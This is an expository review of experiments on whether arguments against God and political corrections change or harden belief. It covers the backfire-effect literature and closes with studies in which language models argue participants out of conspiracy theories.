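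But a believer who grows surer whether or not God grants her request makes the same mistake as one who counts mockery as evidence for her doctrine and ignores its absence. The Muslims in the study may have been thinking of devotion rather than probability, though. A question about "belief in God" could cover both, and a man who turns to God in grief may become more devoted without changing how likely he thinks it is that God exists. Believers in all the religious groups expected people to go on praying whatever had happened before.

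The Muslims' answers may also be unrepresentative. The researchers recruited them through a co-author's family and friends in one town and, as with the other religious groups, excluded people who doubted that God exists. More importantly, the participants predicted how someone's faith would change, and nobody measured an actual change. A person who has learned that hardship strengthens faith will expect it to do so, and may later remember that it did. Researchers could measure actual changes by asking people how sure they are that God exists before an exam or operation, and again once they know the result.

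## Experiments that expose believers to arguments against God

A few researchers have had people read or listen to a direct argument against God and then measured their belief right away. The arguments lowered belief on average, at least for the few minutes the experiments covered.

The best-known experiment used a lecture by Dawkins, at a time when critics complained that books like his polarized readers instead of persuading them. In *The Devil's Advocate*, Shariff, Cohen and Norenzayan (2008) randomly chose 45 of 106 students at Arizona State University to read an excerpt from the lecture and summarize their feelings about his position. The other 61 wrote about their favourite foods.

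In the excerpt, Dawkins attacks the argument from design, which infers a designer from the complexity of living things. He argues that mutation and natural selection can build complex creatures from simple beginnings, so we don't need God to explain them. He also thinks God is improbable, because a being who could create the universe would have to be very complex himself, and believers can't explain where he came from.

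After an unrelated task, the students took a reaction-time test and then rated six statements from 1 to 5, including "I believe in God" and "I consider myself a religious person". Those who had read Dawkins rated themselves as less religious overall (d = 0.70). The gap was widest on belief in God, where they averaged more than a point lower (d = 1.01). The difference on the reaction-time test was smaller (d = 0.40).

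These effects are very large for one short reading, which surprised the researchers. The estimates are also rough because there were so few students. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, run from about 0.3 to 1.1 for the overall rating and from almost zero to 0.8 for the reaction-time test. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a true effect of 0.40 on that test about half the time.

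Shariff and his co-authors did not measure belief beforehand, so they relied on chance to make the two groups equally religious. Most of the students had grown up as Christians, but 17 had grown up with no religion. If 12 of those 17 read Dawkins and five wrote about food, they would make up 27 percent of the Dawkins group and 8 percent of the other. If they also scored two points lower than everyone else on belief in God, the Dawkins group would have started about 0.37 points behind. That is only about a third of the gap the study found, and such an uneven split would be unlikely, so this kind of imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole result.

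However, a ceiling effect could easily have hidden any hardening among the most devout. The researchers did not report separately on especially religious students, and they did not follow up with anyone later. They warned that life in a religious community might soon overwhelm the effect of a brief encounter with Dawkins.

### What the reaction-time test can rule out

Shariff and his co-authors considered two reasons the ratings could have fallen even if the students' beliefs hadn't changed. One was a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want. The other was that the students might usually exaggerate how religious they are, as Americans do when surveys ask how often they go to church, and might have felt free to be more honest after reading Dawkins.

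The researchers therefore added an implicit association test, a sorting task that infers associations from reaction times. Words appear on a screen, and the student sorts them to the left or right as fast as possible. Some are religious, such as "angel" and "soul", some mean true, such as "genuine", and some mean false, such as "bogus". In one round the religious words go on the same side as the true words, and in another they go on the same side as the false words. A student who associates religion with truth should be faster when religious and true words share a side. The score is

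(average time when religion is paired with "false" − average time when religion is paired with "true") ÷ standard deviation of the times.

For example, a student whose response times average 750 milliseconds with the false words and 700 with the true ones, and have a standard deviation of 200, scores 50/200, or 0.25. Differences of about 50 milliseconds are hard to fake, and the students took this test before they answered any questions about their religion. The lower scores after reading Dawkins are therefore some evidence that the students were not just trying to please the experimenter.

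But the test measures associations, which can change while a belief stays the same. Someone who has just read about the theory that NASA faked the moon landings may link "moon landing" with "fake" more quickly for a few minutes while still being just as sure that the landings happened. Reading that God is improbable could have a similar effect. The scores also match people's stated beliefs only loosely. Among the students who wrote about food, the scores' correlation with stated belief in God was 0.42, so one accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in the other.

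### Two arguments in Nairobi

Haushofer and Reisinger (2018), in *Atheist primes reduce religiosity and subjective wellbeing*, tested two arguments on 318 university students in Nairobi, 84 percent of whom called themselves Christian. Each student watched a four-minute video with headphones at a partitioned computer. All versions of the video had the same Kenyan narrator.

The narrator told 117 students that about 24,000 children under five die every day, and that a God who allows this must be either powerless or evil. The narrator also objected to a God who sends people to hell for growing up in the wrong religion, and called belief in God "morally reprehensible". Another 91 students heard a scientific argument much like the one in Dawkins's lecture, and the other 110 heard a talk on why they should eat vegetables every day. All the students then summarized the talk they had heard, answered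 the six questions from the Arizona experiment, and took an implicit association test that used "real" and "imaginary" instead of "true" and "false".

The table shows how each argument changed the average compared with the talk on vegetables. Religiosity and wellbeing are in standard deviations. The implicit results are in points on the test, where one standard deviation is about half a point. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant before any adjustment for the number of comparisons.

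| Measure | Argument from suffering | Scientific argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reported religiosity, everyone | −0.40* | −0.26 |
| Reported religiosity, men | −0.43* | −0.25 |
| Implicit test, everyone | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Implicit test, men | −0.20* | −0.09 |
| Current wellbeing, everyone | −0.03 | +0.35* |
| Current wellbeing, men | −0.38* | +0.19 |

The fall of 0.40 in reported religiosity is equivalent to about 1.7 points on a questionnaire that runs from 6 to 30. The fall of 0.26 after the scientific argument could be due to chance. Haushofer and Reisinger suggest that religious belief may be more vulnerable to emotional appeals than to scientific ones, but the difference between the two arguments was only 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.37 in either direction. That is too uncertain to support their suggestion. The argument about suffering may have been more persuasive, but the two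 may also have worked equally well, or the scientific one slightly better.

Calling the argument from suffering "emotional" is a little misleading. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe defended a well-known version that makes no appeal to feeling. He argued that if some intense suffering serves no greater good, then an all-powerful and perfectly good God does not exist, because such a God would have prevented it. A student in Nairobi could have found reasoning of this kind persuasive without being upset by it.

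After Haushofer and Reisinger adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, none of the results in the table was statistically significant, although the fall in reported religiosity came close (p = 0.07). They had said before analysing the data that they would treat reported and implicit religiosity as separate questions, so the adjustment may be too strict for that result. It matters more for the effects on wellbeing, which are also harder to interpret. The argument from suffering seemed to make men less satisfied with their lives but had almost no effect on the sample as a whole. Hearing about dying children could also lower someone's spirits without affecting their faith. The scientific argument seemed to make people more satisfied, mainly women. Neither talk significantly increased feelings such as guilt, shame or fear, so there is little sign of the discomfort that dissonance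 theory predicts.

### Men, women and cartoon characters

Haushofer and Reisinger conclude that the argument from suffering reduced religiosity in men but not in women. Their figures for reported religiosity don't support such a sharp contrast. Reported religiosity fell by 0.40 in the whole sample and by 0.43 among men, so it must have fallen nearly as much among women. The sample had fewer women than men, which may be why the change in women's ratings was not statistically significant.

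On the implicit test, the argument did affect men significantly more than women. But the men who heard the talk about vegetables averaged 0.21, compared with 0.11 for everyone who heard it, so the women averaged slightly below zero. These women associated religion with reality less than the men did, even though they rated themselves as more religious. Perhaps the test measured something other than belief. Or perhaps the men who heard about vegetables happened to score unusually high, in which case some of the apparent fall among the men who heard the argument was due to chance.

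The researchers had checked the test beforehand with cartoon characters and names from nature. As they expected, students on average linked the cartoon characters with "imaginary" and the names from nature with "real". But individual scores varied so widely that probably more than a third of the students were quicker to link the cartoon characters with "real". The test can therefore help compare large groups, but it is a poor guide to what any one student thinks. The students in Nairobi had also just answered six questions about their faith, which may have brought religious ideas back to mind and weakened any effect on the implicit test.

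Haushofer and Reisinger found little sign of a backfire effect. The students' average score was about 24 out of 30, so most could have given higher answers, unlike the people in Velez and Liu's first experiments. For the scientific argument, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07. Any average hardening was therefore probably tiny, though the beliefs of a minority could still have hardened.

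The researchers thought these students might be harder to persuade than Western ones, because they had heard few atheist arguments and their faith was more ingrained. McGuire's experiments on toothbrushing suggest the opposite, that people who have never heard a belief attacked are easier to persuade because they have no defences ready. The scientific argument had a smaller effect in Nairobi than Dawkins's lecture had in Arizona, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two populations differ.

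### Science as a rival to God

Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley published related experiments in 2009. According to Haushofer and Reisinger, people who read arguments that science can ultimately explain the universe then evaluated God more negatively and science more positively, while arguments that God is the ultimate explanation had the opposite effect. Preston interpreted this to mean that science and religion both claim to explain everything, so people who find one more convincing have less use for the other. In a 2013 study with Ryan Ritter and Justin Hepler, Preston also found that mechanistic explanations of the mind reduced belief in the soul.

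According to Preston, the 2009 effect did not seem to depend on people's religious background (University of Illinois, *God or Science*, 2009). If that is right, religious readers did not react by thinking more highly of God. But Preston and Epley measured how people evaluated God, and someone can feel less warmly towards God without thinking he is less likely to exist.

More teaching about evolution did not make American students less religious, which suggests that science and God do not always compete in this way. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, studied reforms in which states expanded or cut the coverage of evolution in their science standards. He compared students in neighbouring school years and found that those with more coverage knew more about evolution, were more likely to believe in it as adults, and were more likely to work in the life sciences.

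These students learned the science that Dawkins presents in his lecture, but probably not his conclusion that it leaves no role for God. A Christian can accept evolution and believe that God used it to create species. Timing may also matter, since Arold studied adults years after they left school, while Shariff and his colleagues tested people within an hour of exposing them to Dawkins's argument.

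There is still little evidence from experiments with direct arguments, and nobody seems to have repeated the Arizona experiment exactly. Norenzayan, who co-wrote the Arizona study, also co-wrote an influential 2012 paper which reported that prompting people to think analytically made them less religious. *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)* (Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues, 2017) repeated one of that paper's experiments with 941 people and found almost no effect. That experiment contained no argument against God, but the failed replication is a reason to distrust large effects from small studies in the same field.

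For a thesis at Michigan State University, John M. Phillips gave 132 psychology students questionnaires about religious belief and dogmatism. Four weeks later, 51 of them heard a recorded attack on dogmatism and answered again, while 22 others answered again before hearing it. The recording had no significant effect on religious belief. Phillips could easily have missed a modest effect with a comparison group of 22. Believers may also agree that dogmatism is bad without thinking the criticism applies to them.

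### Why Batson's believers may have reacted differently

The Presbyterian girls in Batson's experiment who accepted a report that Jesus was not divine became surer that he was, whereas the students in Arizona and Nairobi became less religious on average. The report may not have hardened the girls' belief, since Batson, unlike the later researchers, had no comparison group who read something harmless. If believers in such a group would also have given higher ratings the second time, the experiments do not conflict.

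Both results could also be genuine. Batson singled out the believers who accepted the challenge as true, while the later researchers averaged over everyone who read or heard a challenge. If a few students in Arizona had accepted Dawkins's argument and become more fervent, the average would not have shown it, because many more students moved the other way.

The kind of challenge may matter too. A girl who believed Batson's news report had to accept that someone had apparently disproved the central claim of her religion. A student who read Dawkins's argument could agree that evolution explains the eye and become only slightly less sure of God. If people defend themselves hardest when they have most to lose, the report should have provoked more resistance than Dawkins's argument. Most of the students in Frederickson and Winter's study stopped believing that the Bible has no inconsistencies,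 but they had less to lose, because they could give up that belief and still be Christians.

Batson emphasized the girls' public commitment to their belief. This is a plausible explanation, because someone who has just told other people that Jesus is divine would be embarrassed to back down a few minutes later, though the embarrassment might affect her rating but not her belief. Nobody asked the students in Arizona or Nairobi to declare anything first, and in Nairobi they answered behind partitions.

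The girls were probably also more devout, since Batson recruited them through a church youth programme. Devout people may have a stronger motive to defend their faith. In an experiment in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, more religious people reported more dissonance after a prompt about God, but not after one about baseball. Devout people may also judge the arguments differently. Tobia's *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?* found that religious belief affected how even philosophers and theologians analysed arguments about God. Such a bias would better explain why belief resists criticism than why it hardens. The Nairobi results also make devoutness alone a less convincing explanation, because most of those students were Christians who rated their religion as important, and their average still fell.

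The setting could have affected the two groups' answers in opposite directions. Girls who joined a study through their church may have assumed that the adults around them hoped to see firm faith, and so overstated their belief. Students in a university laboratory may have assumed that the researchers were sceptics, and so understated theirs. A related explanation, from Van Leeuwen's theory, is that religious credence itself is stronger in religious settings. Researchers who asked only for ratings could not tell these explanations apart.

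### An experiment that could explain the difference

To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to vary them within one experiment. They could recruit both devout and casual Christians and ask them privately how sure they are that Jesus was divine. Several weeks later, each person would read a news report against that doctrine, a philosophical argument against it, or something unrelated. A randomly chosen half would declare their belief in front of others before reading. Everyone would then rate their belief in private, and again three months later.

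Suppose the believers start at an average of 80 out of 100. If Batson was right about public commitment, criticism should raise the average to perhaps 84 among those who had declared their belief and lower it to perhaps 76 among those who had not, while people who read something unrelated should stay at 80. If everyone who had declared their belief ended up at 84, whatever they read, then declaring the belief strengthened it and the criticism had no effect. If the news report raised belief and the argument lowered it, whether or not people had declared their belief, then the kind of challenge would explain the results better than public commitment.

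The experiment would need far more people than Batson's 50. Suppose the effect of criticism differs by 0.2 standard deviations between people who declared their belief and people who did not. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference without using the earlier ratings, the experiment would need about 785 people per group. If the earlier ratings correlate with the later ones at 0.85, they account for 0.85², or about 72 percent, of the variation, and using them would reduce the number to about 220 per group. Three texts, each with and without a declaration, make six groups, or roughly 1,300 people in total.

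The researchers could add a group that reads an equally hostile attack on the doctrine that gives no reasons, to test whether the argument itself makes a difference. In a similar comparison described in *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI system about conspiracy theories were much less persuasive when the system was told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument. The researchers could also hold half of the sessions in a church hall and half in a university laboratory, with the same texts and questions, to see how much people's answers depend on the setting.

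## Experiments on political attitudes and factual corrections

Researchers know much more about how people respond to criticism of their political views than about how they respond to criticism of their religion. In the early political experiments, evidence seemed to make people surer of whatever they already thought. Later researchers used control groups and thousands of participants, and found that evidence usually shifts people's views slightly toward the conclusion it supports.

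### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Much of this research goes back to a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which Guess and Coppock describe and repeat in an appendix to their own study. Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 students at Stanford University and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had made up, one showing that the death penalty deterred murder and one showing that it did not.

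The students read about each study in two stages. They first saw a card that gave only the result. Then they read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the replies to them. After each stage they rated how much their attitude had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Positive numbers in the table are moves towards supporting the death penalty.

| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
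|---|---|---|
| Result only: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: it does not deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full details: it deters | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full details: it does not deter | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When the students knew only a study's result, both groups shifted in the direction it pointed. Once they had read the details, each group reported moving towards its own side, whichever study it had just read about. Over both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it. Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence polarizes people because people accept the study they like and find fault with the other. The students did rate the study on their own side as better conducted, by 3.1 points among supporters and 1.8 among opponents.

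But the students did not have to find the faults themselves, because the researchers had supplied objections to both studies. Similarly, if a Christian read Dawkins's argument with a theologian's criticisms printed underneath, she might become more confident that God exists, but possibly because of the theologian's criticisms.

The students also had to judge how much their own attitudes had changed, which people may not do well. A woman who rates her support for the death penalty at 80 out of 100 both before and after reading may still say she has become more favourable, perhaps because the reading reminded her how strongly she feels. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in the changes people reported on capital punishment, and it was generally stronger among those with extreme views. Miller's team and other researchers also compared people's attitudes before and after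 reading. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found polarization.

Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that a few people did move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Other participants started out neutral and ended up with a moderate opinion. This also makes a group look more divided, though these people had no firm belief to harden.

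Comparing attitudes before and after the students read the evidence can also mislead, because Lord and his colleagues picked students with strong views and regression to the mean could hide some polarization. The experiment needed a comparison group that read different evidence, but it had none.

Guess and Coppock supplied one. They gave 118 people the same mixed evidence as the Stanford students, and these people reported even larger moves, of 2.6 points towards the death penalty among supporters and 3.1 points away from it among opponents. They were one of six groups in an experiment with 686 participants. The other groups read two reports that the death penalty deters crime, two that it does not, two inconclusive ones, or an inconclusive report with one of the others. (These figures include small corrections from *Errata*, a later note on the published paper.)

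Supporters who read two hostile reports ended up about 0.7 points less supportive, on a seven-point scale, than supporters who read two favourable reports, and about half a point less supportive than those who read two inconclusive ones. If hostile evidence had hardened their views, they should have ended up the most supportive. Opponents' attitudes also differed in the direction of the evidence, but only by about 0.2 points between two hostile and two favourable reports. People can therefore say that they have become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, even though the evidence against their view alone moves them towards the other side.

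### Choosing one's own arguments

In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published experiments on students' views about gun control and affirmative action. Guess and Coppock credit them with describing three habits that protect political opinions. People rate arguments for their own side as stronger, argue against opposing arguments (the disconfirmation bias that Edwards and Smith had studied), and choose to read arguments they already agree with when they have a choice. Taber and Lodge reported that attitudes became more extreme, especially among students who knew a lot about politics or held strong views to begin with.

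Someone who chooses to read mostly arguments she agrees with can become more confident even if every criticism she reads weakens her belief. Suppose she is 80 percent confident, so that her odds are 4 to 1, and she reads four arguments for her view and one against it. If each supporting argument multiplies her odds by 1.25 and the opposing one halves them, she ends up 83 percent confident. Someone who measured her confidence before and after might blame the opposing argument for the rise, but without it she would have reached 91 percent.

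A churchgoer who hears fifty sermons and one atheist lecture in a year could become more devout in the same way. To measure the lecture's effect, researchers would have to compare her with churchgoers who heard only the sermons.

### Weapons of mass destruction

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) popularised the term "backfire effect". It examined what happens when a newspaper reports a politician's misleading claim and then corrects it. In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read an invented news story about a speech by President George W. Bush. Bush had warned of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had such weapons. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, in which American investigators concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons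 of mass destruction and no active programme when the United States invaded in 2003.

The students then rated their agreement with a statement claiming that Iraq had stockpiles and an active programme just before the invasion, "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" before American troops arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32 percent of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64 percent of those who had. Among the other 97 students, 22 percent agreed without the correction and 13 percent agreed with it.

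With so few conservatives, the difference depends on the answers of four or five people. The statement's wording also makes the difference hard to interpret. A conservative who learned that investigators had found no weapons might have decided that Saddam must have hidden them, an explanation the statement included. She would then have used what Popper called an immunizing stratagem, and agreed more with the statement as a whole without becoming any surer that the weapons had existed. Nyhan and Reifler counted the idea that Saddam hid the weapons as part of the misperception because the Duelfer Report contradicts it. Other political scientists had treated it as one interpretation of the failure to find any.

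Nyhan and Reifler tried again in spring 2006 with 197 students and a simpler statement about Iraq's weapons. This time, conservatives who read the correction were less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The change in wording may explain the reversal, but Nyhan and Reifler also suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war, or had followed the Bush administration in no longer using the weapons to justify it. The correction did not seem to work on conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them, and the researchers thought of the comparison after seeing the results.

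The same students read three other corrections. One concerned Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. The correction was that revenue had fallen sharply after the first tax cuts in 2001 and was still below its 2000 level in 2004. Among 60 conservatives, agreement with the claim was 36 percent without the correction and 67 percent with it. This statement had no clause like the one about hidden weapons, so awkward wording is a less convincing explanation for this result.

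The next correction addressed a claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only restricted federal funding for it. Moderates and conservatives who read the correction believed the claim less. Liberals resisted the correction, meaning that their belief did not change significantly. The last correction addressed a claim by the film-maker Michael Moore about the motives for the war in Afghanistan and had no significant effect on anyone.

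The corrections appeared to harden conservatives' beliefs about the weapons in 2005 and about the tax cuts in 2006. In the 2006 experiments, Nyhan and Reifler randomly attributed the stories to the *New York Times* or Fox News. The source made no significant difference, so the conservatives were probably not just reacting against a newspaper they disliked.

### The search for more backfire effects

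Nyhan and Reifler wrote that corrections "can sometimes" increase misperceptions, but other writers were less careful. *Nudges in a post-truth world*, an article on ethics, states that the effect "has been documented many times". The American journalism institute Poynter (2016) noted that researchers had already cited Nyhan and Reifler's study 462 times, and that many journalists and politicians were declaring a "post-truth" era in which facts no longer mattered to voters.

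Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who were graduate students when the study came out, told Poynter that they had expected to find backfire among both liberals and conservatives, and had planned to identify which issues provoked it in each group. They therefore chose the most divisive politicians and claims they could find at the height of the 2016 presidential primaries. For example, they corrected Hillary Clinton's reference to an "epidemic of gun violence" by telling participants that gun violence had fallen by about half over 20 years.

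In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) report five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They found no correction that reliably made people believe a false claim more strongly. An earlier version of the study, with 36 issues and 8,100 people, had one exception, the claim about weapons in Iraq. A complicated question about the weapons reproduced the backfire effect, but the effect disappeared when Wood and Porter asked a simpler one. This supports the idea that conservatives in 2005 were responding to the question's wording.

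Wood told Poynter that people were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. When a correction contradicted their own side, they usually still moved some of the way towards the facts. In the terms used earlier, a correction that contradicted the Democratic side might move a loyal Democrat from 80 to 76 and a Republican from 80 to 65.

In a summary of the study published under the same title, Flynn and Li attribute the result to laziness, since arguing against a correction takes effort that most people avoid. If they are right, backfire should be more common among people who enjoy arguing or have replies ready, and a survey of the general public would include few of them.

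### Two experiments on guns and wages

Wood and Porter corrected facts, while Guess and Coppock also tried to change people's opinions on policy, which are closer to the commitments that people supposedly defend. In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they ran an experiment on a representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw graphs from an invented study in which states with strict gun laws had less gun violence, others saw graphs in which those states had more, and a control group saw no graphs.

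Among people who had previously supported stricter laws, 93 percent of the control group still did, compared with about 85 percent of those who saw the graphs suggesting that strict laws don't work. Opponents of stricter laws hardly reacted to either version of the graphs, and neither supporters nor opponents changed much on a broader measure of views on gun policy. The country was debating guns at the time, and many people had probably already heard enough that the graphs made little difference to them.

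In another experiment, Guess and Coppock showed 1,169 people two short videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who watched videos about dull wage regulations, supporters of a high minimum wage wanted the minimum to be about $1.20 lower after two videos against it, and opponents wanted it about $1.20 higher after two videos in favour. Some may just have picked up a figure that a presenter mentioned, but people also shifted in these directions when asked whether they favoured any increase.

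Across the two experiments and the one on capital punishment, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. The exception, among supporters of gun control, was tiny and could easily be due to chance. Guess and Coppock also looked for hardening among people with extreme views, strong partisans and people who cared a lot about the issue. The only sign of it was among people who said gun control was not important to them, the reverse of what theories of backfire predict. It disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of groups they had examined.

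They also checked whether opinions became more spread out, a possible sign that a minority had hardened. The graphs about guns did not spread opinions out. Opinions varied more among some people who watched one video on each side of the wage debate than among those who watched the dull videos, with a standard deviation of $4.28 instead of $2.77, so a few of them may have hardened.

### Unreliable questions

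Backfire is rare, but several research teams have reported it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues attribute these reports to unreliable measures of belief. Their 2020 review covered 31 studies, which had used 72 measures. Half of these measures were single questions, which tend to be less reliable because there are no other answers to average out a careless one. If reliability made no difference, about half of the reported backfire effects should have come from single questions, but 81 percent did.

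Their 2022 experiments, which used the false claims about Marmite and other subjects, tested this more directly. Corrected people did not raise their ratings more often than uncorrected people for any of the claims, but corrections of some claims seemed to backfire much more often than others. In the first experiment, between 5 and 32 percent of corrected people raised their rating, depending on the claim. Differences in how consistently uncorrected people rated the claims accounted for 37 percent of this variation, and for 53 percent of the variation in the second experiment.

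The researchers also asked participants how important each claim was to them and to society. Corrections did not backfire more often when the claim was important or strongly believed. In the second experiment, corrections of the least believed claims seemed to backfire most, but regression to the mean would produce this pattern.

People can answer even a good question inconsistently. Swire-Thompson and her co-authors point out that people may have no settled opinion about testosterone treatment or a British yeast spread, and may make one up each time someone asks. Devout people probably answer questions about God much more consistently. If their ratings rose after they heard an argument against God, it would be harder to attribute the rise to careless answers.

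### Facts that change and opinions that stay

By 2021 Nyhan had concluded that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice". He cited two meta-analyses from 2017 and 2018, which combined the results of many studies and found that corrections are moderately effective. Corrections work less well on real political issues than on invented ones, and the average effects may be overstated because journals are more likely to publish successful experiments.

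Many false beliefs have nevertheless lasted. In 2015, 51 percent of Republicans still thought that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan attributes this to causes other than backfire. The effect of a correction can last for weeks but often fades, as it did after Obama released his birth certificate. People also keep hearing the false claim from politicians they trust, and they seldom see the correction. Before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of people who read a false or dubious article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check.

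People can also accept a correction without changing their mind about anything else. Nyhan and Reifler joined Porter and Wood to test corrections of Donald Trump's claims about crime. Trump's supporters became more accurate in their beliefs about crime, but thought no worse of Trump. In Wood and Porter's own experiments, people who saw a correction had the same policy preferences as people who didn't. In the death penalty experiment, opponents who read two reports that the penalty deters crime were about a point more inclined to believe that it does than opponents who read two reports that it doesn't. The two groups' attitudes to the penalty itself differed by only 0.2 points.

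None of this has to be irrational. A person who thinks it is wrong for the state to kill has no reason to change her mind if she learns that executions deter murder, and a Trump supporter may already have expected politicians to exaggerate. But people also find new ways to protect an opinion when they give up a factual belief that supported it. Nyhan describes studies in which people accepted an unwelcome fact and then blamed somebody else for it or decided that the source was untrustworthy.

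### Reports of hardening since then

*Is the "backfire effect" real?*, a February 2026 post on the blog The Logic of Science, lists 15 papers published between 2013 and 2023 that looked for backfire and did not find it. The list leaves out studies that did find it, so it can't show how common the effect is, but it covers many subjects besides American elections. One of the papers, *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated a 2017 study in which correcting myths about vaccines had seemed to spread them. The new study used several questions on each point instead of one, repeated them a week later, and did not reproduce the effect. *Processing political misinformation* describes two experiments on Trump's statements in which belief in the false ones stayed lower after a correction than before it.

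A few studies still report hardening under particular conditions. The clearest case is Velez and Liu's finding about vitriolic attacks.

Distrust of the critic may have a similar effect. In an experiment from *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, participants read denials of claims they had probably never heard, such as that a sports arena had caused a government deficit. If they had reason to distrust the source, they relied more on the false claim when answering questions in their own words. One participant reasoned that since these people denied it was the arena, it probably was. The effect did not appear on rating scales. The participants were also forming a new belief, while a believer listening to an atheist already has one. But a Christian who thinks atheists are out to deceive her could reason the same way and treat an atheist's confident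 denial as a reason to believe.

Other examples come from research on climate policy. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* says that Republicans became less supportive of action on climate change after learning about its effects on health, and that strong believers in free markets reacted badly to hearing that climate scientists agree. The article proposes that people adjust the opinions they express to fit what those around them seem to think, while trying to stay true to themselves. If so, people's stated opinions could move away from a message while their private opinions stay the same. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports that, surprisingly, an environmental message made left-wing participants somewhat less willing to act. Its authors thought that poor measurement or a demand effect might explain this.

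Correcting a false belief about vaccines can make some people less willing to vaccinate. In a 2014 study by Nyhan, Reifler and others, American parents who read that there is no evidence linking a common childhood vaccine to autism became less likely to believe in the link. But those who were already hostile to vaccines also became less willing to vaccinate a future child, perhaps because they thought of other objections once they had lost the one about autism. Nyhan and Reifler found something similar with flu vaccine the following year. Whether a correction like this appears to succeed or backfire therefore depends on whether researchers ask people what they believe or whether they would vaccinate.

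### From a fact to a doctrine

Theories of backfire apply most clearly to partisans defending their party at the height of an election campaign. Even these partisans rarely hardened their views, so it is unlikely that religious people routinely harden theirs when someone criticises their religion. But the political experiments are a better guide to some religious beliefs than to others.

No correction in these experiments required anyone to give up as much as a Christian who decided that Jesus never rose from the dead. She would have to reconsider what she prays to, how she spends her Sundays and whether she will see her dead parents again. A Republican who accepts that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction can still support the war, the president and the party, much as Frederickson and Winter's students could admit inconsistencies in the Bible and remain Christians. Swire-Thompson and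 her colleagues found that corrections of important claims were no more likely to backfire, but those claims were about matters such as the gender pay gap, and few people organise their lives around what they believe causes it.

Political corrections can also cite people who have checked the facts. Investigators searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction, and economists can add up tax receipts, but a critic of religion can cite such checks only on side issues such as a date or a relic. Opinions on the death penalty are a closer comparison, because they rest partly on moral convictions that no study can settle. Opponents of the death penalty conceded much of the factual point but kept nearly all of their opposition. By analogy, believers who hear a good argument might give up a supporting claim and remain almost as sure that God exists.

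Religious people may also be better prepared than voters to resist corrections. If most people accept corrections because arguing is too much trouble, a woman who has heard replies to the usual objections since Sunday school can dismiss those objections with little effort. She will also hear her religion's side again within a week. Nyhan thinks corrections fade partly because trusted politicians keep repeating the original claim, and a preacher does the same for a doctrine. Because she trusts her preacher, he might persuade her more by admitting a difficulty than an atheist could. Nyhan recommends this approach for climate change, citing Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian.

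Finally, most of these experiments gave people a paragraph, a graph or a few minutes of video. Participants who thought of an objection had nobody to discuss it with, so they could keep their belief because of a doubt that any competent critic would have answered.

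## Long conversations with a critic

A critic in conversation can answer objections as they come up, unlike a leaflet. Researchers could seldom test how much this matters, because they would have needed many patient experts who knew about whatever each participant believed. Researchers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of those experts.

The usual design comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). A participant describes a conspiracy theory she finds convincing, such as a plot behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and gives her evidence for it. A language model condenses this into one sentence, and she rates her confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers keep only people who answer 50 or more. They give the model her reasons and rating, and instruct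 it to persuade her that the theory is wrong. She and the model exchange three rounds of messages over about eight minutes, then she rates the sentence again. A randomly chosen control group talks to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether cats make better companions than dogs.

In two experiments with 2,190 believers, the arguments lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than the unrelated conversations. These are effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, around ten times what Coppock reports for a typical political message. The researchers left out everyone who answered below 50, which narrows the spread of scores and makes those effects look larger. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who argued with the model ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers asked these participants again after ten days and two months,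 and found no sign that their belief had recovered.

People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved less than others. Their belief fell by an average of 5.8 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.4, so even this group's belief probably did not harden.

People can become much less confident in a belief and still be resisting the evidence against it. In a later experiment in *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. A person who moved that far would have cut her odds that the theory was true from about 4.1 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. That is the right change for evidence that is only about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, and the evidence against a faked moon landing is far stronger. Among those who started above 50, 23 percent ended below it, so most still leaned towards their theory or were undecided at the end.

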